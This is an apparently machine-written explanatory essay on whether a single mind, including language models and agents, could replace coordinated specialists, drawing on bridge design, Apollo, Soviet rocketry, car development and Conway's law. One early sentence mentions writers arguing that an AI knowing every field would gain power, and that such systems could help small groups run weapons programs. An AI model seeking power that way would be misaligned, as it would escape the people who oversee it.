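# One Mind or Many Specialists: Combining Fields of Knowledge in Complex Projects

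## The question and the ideas it rests on

Complex projects draw on more knowledge than one person can learn, so people divide it among specialists and spend part of their effort keeping the specialists' work consistent. Language models, computer programs trained on text from nearly every field, might make some of that division unnecessary. How much effort they could save depends on why dividing the work creates extra effort. Some of that effort arises because specialists do not understand one another's fields, but the rest has other causes that a system that knew every field would also face.

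The answer matters because large projects, such as weapons or vaccine programs, have so far needed many specialists working together. Anyone who wanted to run one had to find these people, pay them and persuade them to cooperate. A system that replaced most of them would let much smaller groups attempt such projects. Some writers since 2008 have argued that a machine with knowledge of every field would itself gain power that way.

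A small piece of a bridge is enough to set out the terms.

### Two specialists and one footing

A bridge support can stand on a spread footing, a concrete slab that passes the bridge's load into the ground. Two people usually design the footing. A structural engineer works out how loads travel through the deck and columns. A geotechnical engineer, who specializes in soil, works out how far the ground will settle under those loads and when it will give way. Each practices a specialty, a body of knowledge and skill that takes years to learn.

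The footing must be big enough that the ground beneath it sinks no more than the bridge can tolerate, usually an inch or two. Caltrans' *Shallow Foundations for Bridges* (2021), a manual from California's transportation department, gives an example on sandy ground in which a footing 10 feet wide and 64 feet long settles one inch under a load of about four million pounds. A footing of a different width would settle by a different amount under the same load. The structural engineer therefore needs the soil specialist's calculations to set the footing's size, but the soil specialist can't finalize them until the size is known. This is a dependency, meaning that a choice in one part of a project changes what is right in another.

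Caltrans handles the dependency by having the two specialists send the work back and forth. Its ten steps come down to these:

1. The structural engineer sends the plans and a first guess at the size of each footing.
2. The soil specialist checks the ground at that depth and calculates how much pressure it can take within the permitted settlement. Nobody knows the loads yet, so the specialist does this for at least five widths and sends back tables.
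3. The structural engineer feeds the tables into design software, which calculates the loads and the footing sizes, and returns the results.
4. If nothing in the tables is acceptable, the whole procedure starts again from a new guess.
5. Otherwise the soil specialist checks the chosen footing against the actual loads. This includes checking that neighboring supports will not settle too unevenly, since a bridge with several spans typically tolerates only half an inch of difference.

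The tables in the second step are an interface, meaning the point where two specialists' work meets and whatever they have agreed about it. The agreement can fail even when the numbers are right. Parkhill (2016), in *Common Misunderstandings with Geotechnical Work*, describes soil reports that give a stiffness for the ground without making clear whether it applies to a test plate one foot square or to the entire foundation. A structural engineer who guesses wrong then applies a correct number to the wrong area.

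A handoff occurs when one worker passes unfinished work, with some of its context, to another. Coordination cost is the time, effort and errors that come from dividing work among several minds. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) proposed seeing coordination as managing dependencies among activities, which fits the footing well. Part of the footing's coordination cost is visible on paper, where the soil specialist calculates figures for five or more widths although the builders pour only one. The rest is waiting, restarts and what Caltrans' *Shallow Foundations* (2025) calls "constant communication" between the two throughout the design.

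An engineer trained in both specialties would still have to repeat the calculations, because load, size and settlement depend on one another. But that engineer could try one width, look at the result and try the next without preparing tables or waiting for a reply. This would save much of the time and effort that two specialists spend on coordination.

### Missing expertise and missing project context

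The structural engineer and the soil specialist each lack the other's expertise and the other's project context. Expertise is the general knowledge of a field that someone has before the project starts. Project context is what someone knows about this particular project's decisions, data, reasons and current state.

If the structural engineer went back to university and learned everything there is to know about soils, they would still not know what the drill brought up at this site. If the soil specialist instead handed over the full drilling record, a structural engineer without that training would have all the context but could not use it to estimate how far the footing will settle. The record consists largely of blow counts, the number of hammer blows it takes to drive a sampling tube a set distance into the ground. In Caltrans' example, the corrected counts run from 32 just below the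 footing to 68 some twenty feet further down.

Parkhill's account of ordinary building projects shows how much damage a lack of context can do on its own. The soil engineer usually does the analysis before anyone has settled the ground levels, decided on a basement or calculated the loads. The engineer has the necessary expertise but must guess at the facts of the project. Colleagues rarely call back to check the guesses, so the engineer makes cautious ones, and the footings end up larger than necessary. From experience in Utah, Parkhill estimates that revising the figures once the loads are known costs less than $500 and typically saves $15,000 to $35,000 in footings, on buildings of 40,000 to 100,000 square feet. The mechanism is clear enough, but the exact ratio shouldn't be relied on because it comes from one practitioner's estimate.

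A person with both specialties would have avoided the waste only by also doing both jobs and returning to the soil calculation after the structural design had begun. If hired only to write an early soil report, that person would have to guess too. Some of the caution also has to do with who bears the blame. According to ENR's *Structural and Geotechnical Engineers Call for Collaboration*, experts at an engineering conference agreed that both professions hedge their risks, the soil engineers by building uncertainty into their recommendations and the structural engineers by building finality into their drawings. Parkhill traces most of the variation between soil engineers' answers to owners who never say how much risk they will accept in exchange for a cheaper building. Somebody has to ask the owner for that information, because study in any field can't supply it.

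The same limit applies to machines. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) gave language models a puzzle whose clues were divided among several workers. Small models that pooled and checked all the clues solved it far more often than a model almost nine times larger that reasoned from partial views. Greater ability helps a model use the facts it receives but doesn't supply the missing ones.

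### Three things "one mind" can mean

In the plainest sense, "one mind" means one person. A person can remember a project's context for years, including things nobody wrote down, but has time to master only a few specialties.

A language model has the opposite strengths. It is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training stores a great deal of factual knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from the company that makes the Claude models, calls this knowledge parametric memory. It corresponds to very broad expertise. Few people could do more than one of the things that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a single underlying model did. The model produced complete designs for three working electronic devices, settled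 two unsolved questions about black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

(Many language models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each piece of text through only a few of many internal subnetworks, but these "experts" are not specialists in the human sense: Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that each one covers many unrelated fine-grained features, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that each serves several fields, with some preference among them.)

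No model's weights contain drilling records from a site that opened last week, so those records have to enter through the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Anthropic's tutorial equates a million tokens with about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The written calculations for one footing would fit easily, but the full records of a large project, with every drawing, test result and email, probably would not. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills.

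An agent does much of the practical work. It is a language model that plans, uses tools and reads the results in a loop. An agent can open files, search for documents and run calculations, so it can collect some of the missing context without help if the facts exist in a form it can reach. It can get other facts only if a person supplies them on request.

An agent fills its context window on long tasks. A common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes everything so far and continues from the summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose subtle details whose importance only becomes apparent later. Compaction is effectively a handoff from a model to itself. An agent some weeks into a project may be more like the latest in a series of engineers, each working from the previous one's notes, than like an engineer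 who has been there since the first day.

The third meaning of "one mind" is many copies of one model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define a single-agent system as one in which one model does all the perception, planning and action in a single sequential loop. In a multi-agent system, several agents communicate through messages or shared memory. Copies of one model have the same weights, and so the same expertise, but each has its own context window. Anthropic notes that a copy given a side task by a lead agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of one or two thousand. Some of what the agents know is lost when they compress it into messages, and Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax".

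Copying a model removes the gap in expertise but not the gap in project context. Suppose two copies work on the bridge, one with the structural drawings in its context window and the other with the drilling record. Either could read a soil table correctly. They should misunderstand what a stiffness value refers to less often than two people from different professions would, though an ambiguous number is still ambiguous when both readers have the same training. But neither copy has the information in the other's window until it receives it in a message.

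### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Anyone comparing one mind with several has to hold the total information, effort and time fixed, or at least make clear which of them vary. If an engineer with both specialties designed a better footing than a pair of specialists did, the reason may be that the engineer had more information than either of them, put in more hours or had a later deadline.

When people do the work, a comparison between one generalist and a team of specialists cannot hold both total effort and time equal. Five specialists who work for a month put in five person-months. A lone generalist needs five months to match that effort, and can put in only a fifth of it by the same deadline. Holding effort equal shows which arrangement makes better use of labor, while holding time equal shows which finishes more by a given date. Both comparisons are valid, and a generalist could easily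 do better than the team in one and worse in the other.

Researchers studying AI agents face the same choice. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons gave single agents and teams different instructions, tools or amounts of computing, so nobody could tell what caused the difference in results. Their experiments keep all three equal. To equalize computing, they give each team member fewer rounds of work and the single agent proportionally more. This keeps total effort constant but not elapsed time, since team members can work in parallel.

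When a team's members hold different information, the usual standard of comparison is the full-information individual, one person or agent who receives all of it. This standard grew out of psychological experiments on group decisions in the 1980s, although according to Han's summary of that research, those experiments generally used a second group with complete information. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) apply the individual version to AI agents. They extract a set of facts from contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code, with each fact necessary and all of them together sufficient for a correct decision. Then they either give one model the whole set or divide it among a team of agents. The question, facts, underlying model and scoring are the same in both cases, and the teams succeed 22.9 percentage points less often than the single model.

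Every agent in that comparison has the same expertise, so missing knowledge of a field cannot explain the gap. The gap reflects more than lost messages, because the team also works through a coordinator with a limited budget for questions and replies. The choice of problems also favors the individual. Park and colleagues used only problems that a single model with all the facts had solved at least once, which excluded any problem that only a team could solve.

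The standard is also generous because a full-information individual is given the project context. On an actual bridge, somebody has to drill the holes, find the right page in the records and ask the owner about risk. When Park and colleagues made their teams find the same facts in the original documents, success fell by a further 19.9 points. A model that knows both structures and soils would have to do that searching too, which affects how much it could gain in real work.

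## Chief engineers and systems engineering, from the 1940s

Building a missile or a car, like building a bridge, requires somebody to gather facts as the work goes on and to know enough about each field to use them. An integrator is a person or system that knows enough about every specialty in a project to decide between them. The large projects after the Second World War had too many parts for one integrator to follow, so their managers split the job between a chief engineer, who settled disagreements between specialties, and written procedures for tracking which parts depended on which.

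### Three rocket programs

Simon Ramo left Hughes Aircraft in 1953 to found a company with Dean Wooldridge, a former Caltech classmate. The Defense Department then asked Ramo to be chief engineer for the first American intercontinental missile, which became the country's largest project, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2017). Ramo had part of the knowledge the project needed, but large rocket engines were other people's specialty. In an oral history for NASA (1999), he recalled leading Hughes' work on guided missiles and on electronics for an air defense system that combined ground radar with piloted interceptors.

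Contractors designed and built the engines, airframes and guidance equipment. The Ramo-Wooldridge company, under a contract for "systems engineering and technical direction", worked out what each part had to do for the whole missile to succeed, and directed the contractors when parts didn't fit together. A heavier warhead, for instance, requires more thrust or shortens the missile's range, so neither the warhead designers nor the engine designers can set its weight alone. The Air Force barred the company from making the missile's hardware, which removed one reason to favor a particular part.

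The Atlas missile is the best-known product of this arrangement but not the best evidence for it, because Atlas used rocket engines and other systems that earlier programs had nearly finished developing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the later Titan and Minuteman missiles were truer examples of systems engineering.

NASA's Apollo program relied more heavily on procedure. By 1963 cost overruns and delays were common, according to Lichtgarn's review of Stephen Johnson's history *The Secret of Apollo*. George Mueller took charge of human spaceflight that year and brought in managers from the Air Force, including General Samuel Phillips as Apollo's director. Phillips asked for Air Force officers to fill 55 posts, mostly in project control and configuration management. He expected NASA's engineers to resist configuration management, according to the military news service DVIDS.

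Configuration management starts from an approved description of every part. An engineer who wants to change a part must propose the change in writing, and each group whose work depends on that part reports how the change would affect its own weight, cost and schedule. A board then accepts or rejects the change. With this procedure, no one has to remember thousands of dependencies, but someone still has to judge whether a safer hatch is worth the extra weight. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program from 1967, chaired the board in Houston and decided the contested cases himself, in front of the engineers who disagreed.

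Johnson credits Mueller and Phillips with reforming Apollo's management, according to NASA (2013). There is no way to test directly how Apollo would have gone without them, but Europe's first joint rocket offers a rough comparison. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, and the joint organization had little authority over any of them. The rocket never put a satellite into orbit. The project also had far less money than Apollo, so weak integration is only one possible cause of the failure.

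In the Soviet Union, integration depended mainly on one person, Sergei Korolev, who led the main missile design bureau. From the late 1940s he chaired an informal council of chief designers for engines, guidance, radio, gyroscopes and launch facilities. The designers settled conflicts by argument or, if that failed, appealed to the government. In the early 1960s Korolev and the engine designer Valentin Glushko could not agree on the propellants for the N1 moon rocket, so Korolev had to turn to a bureau that made aircraft engines. He had a wider view of the project than any other designer but, unlike Low, could not impose a decision on a specialist who disagreed.

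### Brooks's surgical team

Software managers met the same problem in the 1960s. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that the most important quality of a system's design is conceptual integrity. A system has it when every part follows the same few ideas, so someone who has learned one part can guess how the rest works. Brooks thought such a design had to come from one mind, or from very few minds in close agreement.

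One mind can't write a large system in a reasonable time. Brooks therefore separated the architecture, meaning what the system does as its users see it, from building the system. He adopted a proposal by Harlan Mills, another IBM manager, to have a "surgical team" of ten do the building. One programmer, the surgeon, designs and writes the program. A copilot knows all the code and argues with the surgeon but doesn't decide. The other eight are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolmaker, a tester and an expert on the programming language. A project of 200 people would then need agreement among only 20 surgeons.

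The team shares the labor, but the design stays with the surgeon, who keeps the project context and consults the language expert when needed.

Brooks's main evidence was his own mistake. The manager of OS/360's ten architects offered to write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised to meet the schedule with 150 programmers who would otherwise be idle, and Brooks accepted. The specifications still came three months late, and they were worse. Brooks guessed that their lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is weak evidence because it relies on one manager's guess about what would have happened on one project.

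### Car projects under strong and weak managers

Better measurements came from the car industry. Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987), in *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, compared 29 projects at 20 companies in Japan, the United States and Europe. Each project had developed a new or mostly new car that went on sale between 1980 and 1987. Clark and colleagues sorted the projects by who held them together:

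- In a functional structure there was no project manager. Departments such as body engineering coordinated through their own hierarchies and rules.
- A lightweight project manager coordinated the departments but had low status and little influence over the car itself.
- A heavyweight project manager was responsible for every aspect of the car, including its concept, worked directly with the engineers and ranked with the heads of major departments.

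| Structure | Projects | Average engineering hours | Average months from concept to sale | Average number of engineers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | 6 | 6.9 million | 66 | 1,421 |
| Lightweight manager | 19 | 4.4 million | 53 | 573 |
| Heavyweight manager | 4 | 2.3 million | 46 | 333 |

The hours include an estimate of the design work that suppliers and earlier projects had done, because a company that outsourced half its design would otherwise look twice as efficient. The figures for the number of engineers come from only 22 of the projects.

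Some of the gap comes from differences between the cars. After controlling for price, number of body styles and whether the car was one of Japan's tiny "micro-minis", Clark and colleagues still found that heavyweight projects used 4.6 million fewer hours than functional ones. But there were only four heavyweight projects, and most were Japanese. When the researchers also controlled for whether a project was Japanese, the difference fell to 3.4 million hours and the difference in lead time was no longer statistically significant. The companies also chose which project to submit and tended to pick one they considered a success.

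Other factors may explain the difference. Heavyweight managers usually led small teams whose engineers had broad jobs, while at least one company in the sample employed an engineer just for door locks. The economist F. M. Scherer, commenting on the study, suspected that some companies simply had too many engineers, because an engineer told to engineer will find something to do and create work for other engineers. Another commentator, John Meyer, pointed out that American companies had started the 1970s with heavy, rear-wheel-drive cars and so had more to change. Clark replied that every project in the sample came at least one generation after a company's first major response to higher oil prices.

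How engineers passed on their work may have mattered as much as who was in charge. Takeuchi and Nonaka (1986), in *The New New Product Development Game*, compared the traditional process to a relay race, in which each group of specialists finishes its phase before handing over to the next. They recommended something closer to rugby, in which the whole team moves together and passes the ball back and forth. Clark and colleagues studied how this worked for dies, the heavy steel tools that press car body panels into shape. Japanese die designers started before the first prototype car was complete, and body engineers typically sent them three releases of the drawings and discussed the work with them informally and often. American companies also overlapped the two jobs to some extent, but their engineers usually sent two formal releases and talked less. Starting early seems to help only if the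 people who do so keep hearing about changes. Changes accounted for 30 to 50 percent of die costs in the American projects, against 10 to 20 percent in the Japanese ones, and half the American projects reached the market late, against a sixth of the Japanese.

Western companies then copied much of the Japanese system. Ellison, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, found that American and European companies had narrowed the gap by changing how they used suppliers, overlapped phases and managed projects. Nobeoka and Fujimoto (2004), in *製品開発の組織能力* ("Organizational Capability in Product Development"), extended the data to 74 projects launched from 1980 to 1998. Western engineering hours rose again in the late 1990s, even though by about 2000 Western companies rated their project managers as heavyweight as Japanese companies rated theirs. Over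 the whole period, comparable cars took 1 to 1.5 million hours in Japan and 2 to 3.5 million in the West.

This counts against the idea that a manager's rank explains the difference. Two other things had changed less. Western managers still had less responsibility for the concept of the car and how to market it, and Western teams were still much larger. For cars launched in 1995–99, an average of 105 people worked full time on a Japanese project for a year or more, compared with 348 in Europe and 424 in the United States. Nobeoka and Fujimoto put this down to narrow specialties, which Western labor markets define and which a single company can't easily broaden. (They also mention tougher safety and environmental standards as a reason for the rise in Western hours.)

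The samples are too small for firm conclusions, but the most informative result concerns newly designed parts. Raising their share of the car by ten percentage points was associated with about 23 percent more engineering hours in American projects and 15 percent more in European ones, but with no clear increase in Japanese ones. Engineers still have to settle the interfaces of new parts, so one would expect this pattern if the extra hours in the West came from coordination between narrow specialties.

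### What a handoff loses when everyone understands

Working in sequence has a cost even if nobody misunderstands anything. Suppose designer A chooses a number x, designer B chooses a number y, and the total cost of their product is

(x − 4)² + (y − 4)² + xy

The first term belongs to A's specialty and the second to B's. The third is the dependency between them.

1. A ignores y and sets x = 4, which reduces A's own term to zero.
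2. B learns that x is 4 and minimizes what remains, (y − 4)² + 4y. The best choice is y = 2, and the total cost is 0 + 4 + 8 = 12.
3. Someone choosing both numbers together would set x = y = 8/3, at a total cost of about 10.67.

Choosing in sequence costs 12.5 percent more than choosing jointly. B had perfect information and chose the best response, but A had already fixed x at the wrong value.

In a second round, A now minimizes the total cost given y = 2, and x falls to 3. B then raises y to 2.5, and the cost drops to 10.75, which recovers about 94 percent of the loss. Two specialists who are willing to reopen their decisions can therefore get very close to what one mind would do. They need more rounds when the dependency is stronger. With 1.8xy in place of xy, each extra round would remove only about a third of the remaining loss.

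A could also have found the best x at the first attempt by knowing how B would respond to every possible value, but that takes B's expertise. An integrator who knows both fields saves rounds, which helps a lot when each round takes weeks but very little when it takes a minute.

Engineers use a computational method called multidisciplinary design optimization for such problems. For an aircraft wing, one model predicts drag, another predicts weight and strength, and an algorithm varies the wing's shape and internal structure together. If specialists instead take turns, as A and B do, they can get stuck in harder problems at a design that neither can improve alone. The algorithm minimizes a single quantity, so somebody still has to decide how much extra weight to accept for a given reduction in drag.

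### Team X

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which designs planetary missions for NASA, shortened the rounds by setting up Team X in 1995. The team draws up early concepts for space missions with every specialty in one room. Chachere, Kunz and Levitt (2009) watched it work for their paper *The Role of Reduced Latency in Integrated Concurrent Engineering*. About eighteen specialists in fields such as power, propulsion and cost each sat at a computer running models of their own field. A shared database of nearly 4,000 design variables carried changes from one model to the others.

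Designs that had once taken nine months took about three weeks, at less than a third of the variable cost. The specialists spent only nine hours of that time in joint sessions, with preparation before and documentation afterwards. No managers attended. Specialists whose choices conflicted left their desks and settled the matter in a side conversation. A facilitator drew everyone's attention to the larger problems, and the customer's representative made the final decision on anything that affected the mission's scientific goals.

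Chachere and colleagues explain the speed mainly by response latency, the time between asking a question and getting an answer good enough to continue. This is days or weeks in ordinary engineering projects, but it was a few minutes in Team X. Designers A and B would need as many rounds in one room as in two distant offices, but they could finish in a morning. Team X's members were still specialists, so much of the original nine months must have had a cause other than gaps in their expertise. A single system that knew every field would also avoid the waiting, but any team that can get all its specialists into one room at the same time can gain part of that speed advantage.

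That condition is hard to meet, and the comparison is loose because JPL introduced the room, the standing team and the linked models together, and measured the result against its own earlier practice. Other organizations that tried similar methods consistently failed to match JPL's speed, according to Chachere and colleagues. The tools also take work to build. *The Integrated Concurrent Enterprise* (Stagney, 2003) describes a team that listed several thousand items of data its members had been exchanging by hand, then took about three months to build programs that could do this for them.

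The speed doesn't seem to have made the designs careless. JPL compared about ten of the team's cost estimates with what the missions actually cost, and Miyake (2002), in *Advanced Product Development Team*, reports that five came within 10 percent and all but one within 30 percent. There are no matching figures for the old process, so it is hard to say whether accuracy rose or fell. These designs are also only early concepts, and the detailed design of a spacecraft still takes years. Miyake adds that one of the team's official purposes was to turn experienced engineers into "mission generalists", so JPL evidently still wanted people who understood the whole mission.

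### When the chief is busy, wrong or gone

When a chief settles every conflict, decisions have to wait for the chief. Apollo's board shortened the wait by having the affected groups work out the consequences of a change before anyone asked for a decision. Team X does the same through side conversations, with less paperwork. Brooks's surgeon has no similar way to shorten the wait, because the team can't design faster than one person can think.

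Most stories about great chiefs come from projects that succeeded, which makes the chiefs' judgment look better than it was. In 1964 Soviet engineers could not agree whether a lander would sink into dust on the Moon. According to a much-repeated story, Korolev ended the argument with a signed note telling them to assume firm ground. The Luna 9 probe landed safely in February 1966, so people tell the story as an example of decisiveness. But Korolev knew no more about the surface than the others did, and if the probe had sunk, people would probably cite the same note as an example of a chief whom nobody dared to contradict.

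A specialist who sees only one part of a project can't easily challenge the person who sees all of it. Brooks included a copilot partly for this reason, and Apollo's written procedure at least gave every affected group a regular chance to object. In Team X, people sometimes overhear a colleague's mistake and correct it, although Chachere and colleagues cite a rough simulation that couldn't establish whether these corrections improved the results.

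Much of what a chief engineer knows about a project exists only in the chief's memory. Korolev died in January 1966, and the N1 rocket failed on all four of its test flights under his successor, Vasily Mishin. Losing Korolev probably hurt the program, but it was short of money throughout, and the quarrel over engines and the decision not to test the complete first stage on the ground both dated from his time.

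Even a chief engineer who integrates one product well may do so to the detriment of the company's other products. Michael Cusumano, who studied carmakers with Nobeoka, said in an interview with the consulting company TCS that Japanese heavyweight teams had become so self-contained that they shared little with one another, which made new cars expensive for the company as a whole. Fujimoto (1996), in *International Comparison of Product Development Performance in the Automotive Industry*, blamed "excessive design" on too much reliance on the strengths that had made Japanese projects efficient, including strong product managers. Each manager chose what was best for one car, but nobody was responsible for how the choices for different cars interacted across the company.

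## Conway's law and modular design, from 1968

Melvin Conway, an American programmer, argued in 1968 that the design of a system copies the lines of communication in the organization that produces it. Programmers came to call this Conway's law. If it holds, specialists who rarely talk to one another can't produce certain designs, however good each of them is, whereas a single mind would not have that limit.

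### Why a design should copy its organization

Colyer, in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, retells the argument with long quotations from Conway's paper. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can divide the work on a system without some idea of its parts. A manager who sets up one group for a rocket's engine and another for its guidance has already decided that these will be separate parts.
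2. Two parts will work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, because separately designed parts rarely fit by chance.
3. Designers have to communicate to reach that agreement. So wherever two parts work together, the people who designed them must have been in contact.
4. People communicate mostly within their own group. The finished design therefore has many connections inside each group's part and few between the parts of different groups.

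Conway applied the law to more than machines. Investigators of a plane crash, for example, each explain the events that fall within their own expertise, and their combined theory is divided along the same lines as the team.

The law limits what an organization can design but doesn't determine what it will design. Two groups that talk every day can still decide to keep their parts separate. Conway called the relation "a constraint and no more" in a comment quoted in *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* (Verraes, 2022). Verraes, a software consultant, adds that the law works better for new systems than for old ones. Managers who rearrange their teams to improve an existing program often find that its parts are too entangled to be rearranged to match.

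A dependency also remains when people don't communicate about it. A bridge footing will settle under its load whether or not the structural engineer and the soil specialist have spoken.

A designer working alone can connect any part to any other, so the third step sets no limit. Conway believed that two well-chosen people would produce a better system than a hundred, partly because a hundred people need a hierarchy that keeps most of them from communicating directly. The number of possible communication links also grows much faster than the number of people. Conway thought a project reached its turning point when the system's complexity approached the first designer's "limits of comprehension", which would come later for a designer who could comprehend more. At that point the designer is tempted to delegate, and must either simplify the system or lose control of it.

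### Where to cut a design

Even a good designer has to divide a large enough project. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, had already described the kind of system that is easiest to divide, which he called nearly decomposable. Its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. The temperature evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so over a short period one can study each room almost independently of the others.

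A design structure matrix helps engineers find such divisions. It lists every component both down the side and along the top, and an X means that the component in that row depends on the component in that column. This invented example describes a small camera drone, in which the gimbal is the motorized mount that keeps the camera level:

| | Motors | Battery | Frame | Camera | Gimbal | Transmitter |
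| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motors | – | X | X | | | |
| Battery | X | – | X | | | |
| Frame | X | X | – | | | |
| Camera | | | | – | X | X |
| Gimbal | | | X | X | – | |
| Transmitter | | | | X | | – |

The motors depend on the battery because its voltage determines which motors will run, and on the frame because a heavier frame needs more thrust. There are 11 dependencies in all. A company with two teams could divide the components in either of these ways:

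- **By specialty.** Mechanical engineers take the motors, frame and gimbal, and electronics engineers take the battery, camera and transmitter. Six of the 11 dependencies cross the boundary between the teams.
- **By dependency.** A flight team takes the motors, battery and frame, and an imaging team takes the camera, gimbal and transmitter. Only one dependency crosses, that of the gimbal on the frame.

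Dividing the work by dependency means each team needs both mechanical and electronic expertise, which is expensive if every engineer has only one specialty. It would be much cheaper if each worker had expertise in both fields, as a language model does. Broad expertise could therefore help even a project that still needed several teams, because managers could put team boundaries where the dependencies are fewest.

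The count treats all dependencies as equally important, but they rarely are. If the frame shakes in flight, the drone may send back blurred video from a camera that worked well on the bench. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought it a little optimistic to hope that connections between subsystems would matter less than those within them. Such connections are nonlinear, so a small change in one subsystem can have large and unpredictable effects in another.

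Designers can also reduce the number of dependencies. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a program that makes an index. For each line of text, the program makes a version starting from each word, then lists all the versions alphabetically.

The first design has a module, or separately written part, for each of four steps: reading the text, making the versions, sorting them and printing them. A fifth module runs the others in order. Every module relies on how the computer stores the text, with four characters packed into each unit of memory. If a programmer changes the packing, every module has to change too.

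The second design adds a module that only stores the text. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line five, and don't depend on where that character is stored. A change in the packing therefore affects only the storage module. Parnas called this information hiding, because each module hides one design decision from the others. It is the basis of modular design, in which parts depend on one another only through a few fixed interfaces.

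Parnas noted that both designs could produce the same program once a computer had assembled the pieces. They would differ in how much each programmer had to know about the others' work and how much the programmers would have to rewrite later. But to hide the right decisions, a designer has to guess which ones will change. Parnas admitted to an error even in the second design, which unnecessarily fixed the order of the different versions of a line and so ruled out a program that produced them already sorted.

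### How often organizations and designs match

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies that compared a technical system with the organization behind it. They call a match between the two "mirroring". In a mirrored project, people who work on interdependent parts also have some tie that helps them coordinate, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or a common employer.

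Sixty-eight of the studies looked at how common mirroring is:

| What the studies examined | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes in whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within one firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| How firms manage knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

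Across all rows except the last, 70 percent of the studies found mirroring and 8 percent found none. Of the studies of open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software that anyone may read and change, 56 percent found none. The sample isn't random, since software and other information industries are overrepresented, and Colfer and Baldwin had to use their own judgment in sorting the results.

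These figures can't show that communication shapes design, because the design may instead determine who communicates. The sociologist James Thompson argued in 1967, apparently without knowing of Conway, that organizations should group people whose tasks depend on each other. A company that followed this advice would have a structure that mirrored its designs, even if that structure had no effect on them.

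Comparing similar products from different kinds of organization tests Conway's claim more directly. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, paired programs that did similar jobs, one from a close-knit company and the other from a scattered community of volunteers. The volunteers' programs were more modular, as Conway's law predicts. But volunteers may also prefer to join projects whose code is already easy to divide. And a close-knit team can produce a modular design if it sets out to. When outside volunteers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a team at Netscape redesigned it to be more modular without changing what it did.

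Open-source projects are unusually modular, in that a change to one part of the code tends to affect few others. Yet they are often not mirrored, because no fixed group looks after each part. In the FreeBSD operating system, for example, programmers in different parts of the world worked on the same module on the same day. Volunteers can often coordinate without talking, by reading the current code, changing it and seeing whether it still works. Colfer and Baldwin call this stigmergy, a word biologists use for the way insects respond to what other insects have built.

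This weakens the third step of Conway's argument, since designers can sometimes make their parts fit by reading one another's work. They can do this partly because the code holds much of the project context and anyone can easily test a change, neither of which is true of a bridge footing.

### What happens when they don't match

Engineers sometimes fail to discuss dependencies between the parts they design. Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles mapped the dependencies among the components of a large jet engine and asked the design teams which other teams they had dealt with. Some pairs of teams had never discussed an interface that their components shared, and this was more likely when the interface crossed from one subsystem to another. Novelty seems to make such gaps worse. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) reports that engineers on innovative tasks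 paid attention to the wrong dependencies because they didn't fully understand where the modules lay. Coordination is easier for established products. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis*, which covers 100 components at three air conditioning firms, found that firms and suppliers shared less information about loosely connected components when the design was stable.

The organization behind a product can also help predict its faults. At Microsoft, Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues recorded details about the engineers behind each component of the Windows Vista operating system, such as how many had worked on it, how many of them had left and how widely they were spread across the company. These measures were better than measures of the code itself, such as its complexity, at predicting which components would fail after release. A difficult component may attract more engineers and also fail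 more often, so the result doesn't prove that scattered teams caused the failures.

Another 64 studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review examined whether mirroring improves a firm's performance. Mirrored organizations did well in 21 of them, while unmirrored ones did badly in 10 but well in 13. (A few studies fall into more than one category.) Many of the unmirrored organizations that did well were separate companies that had built enough trust over repeated projects to work closely across their boundaries. Researchers tend to pick successful firms to study, so these numbers don't show a firm's odds of doing well with or without mirroring.

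### Would an unlimited mind still want modules?

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to conserve scarce cognitive resources. People can't follow everything, so they put their attention where the dependencies are. This might suggest that a mind able to follow everything would not need modules.

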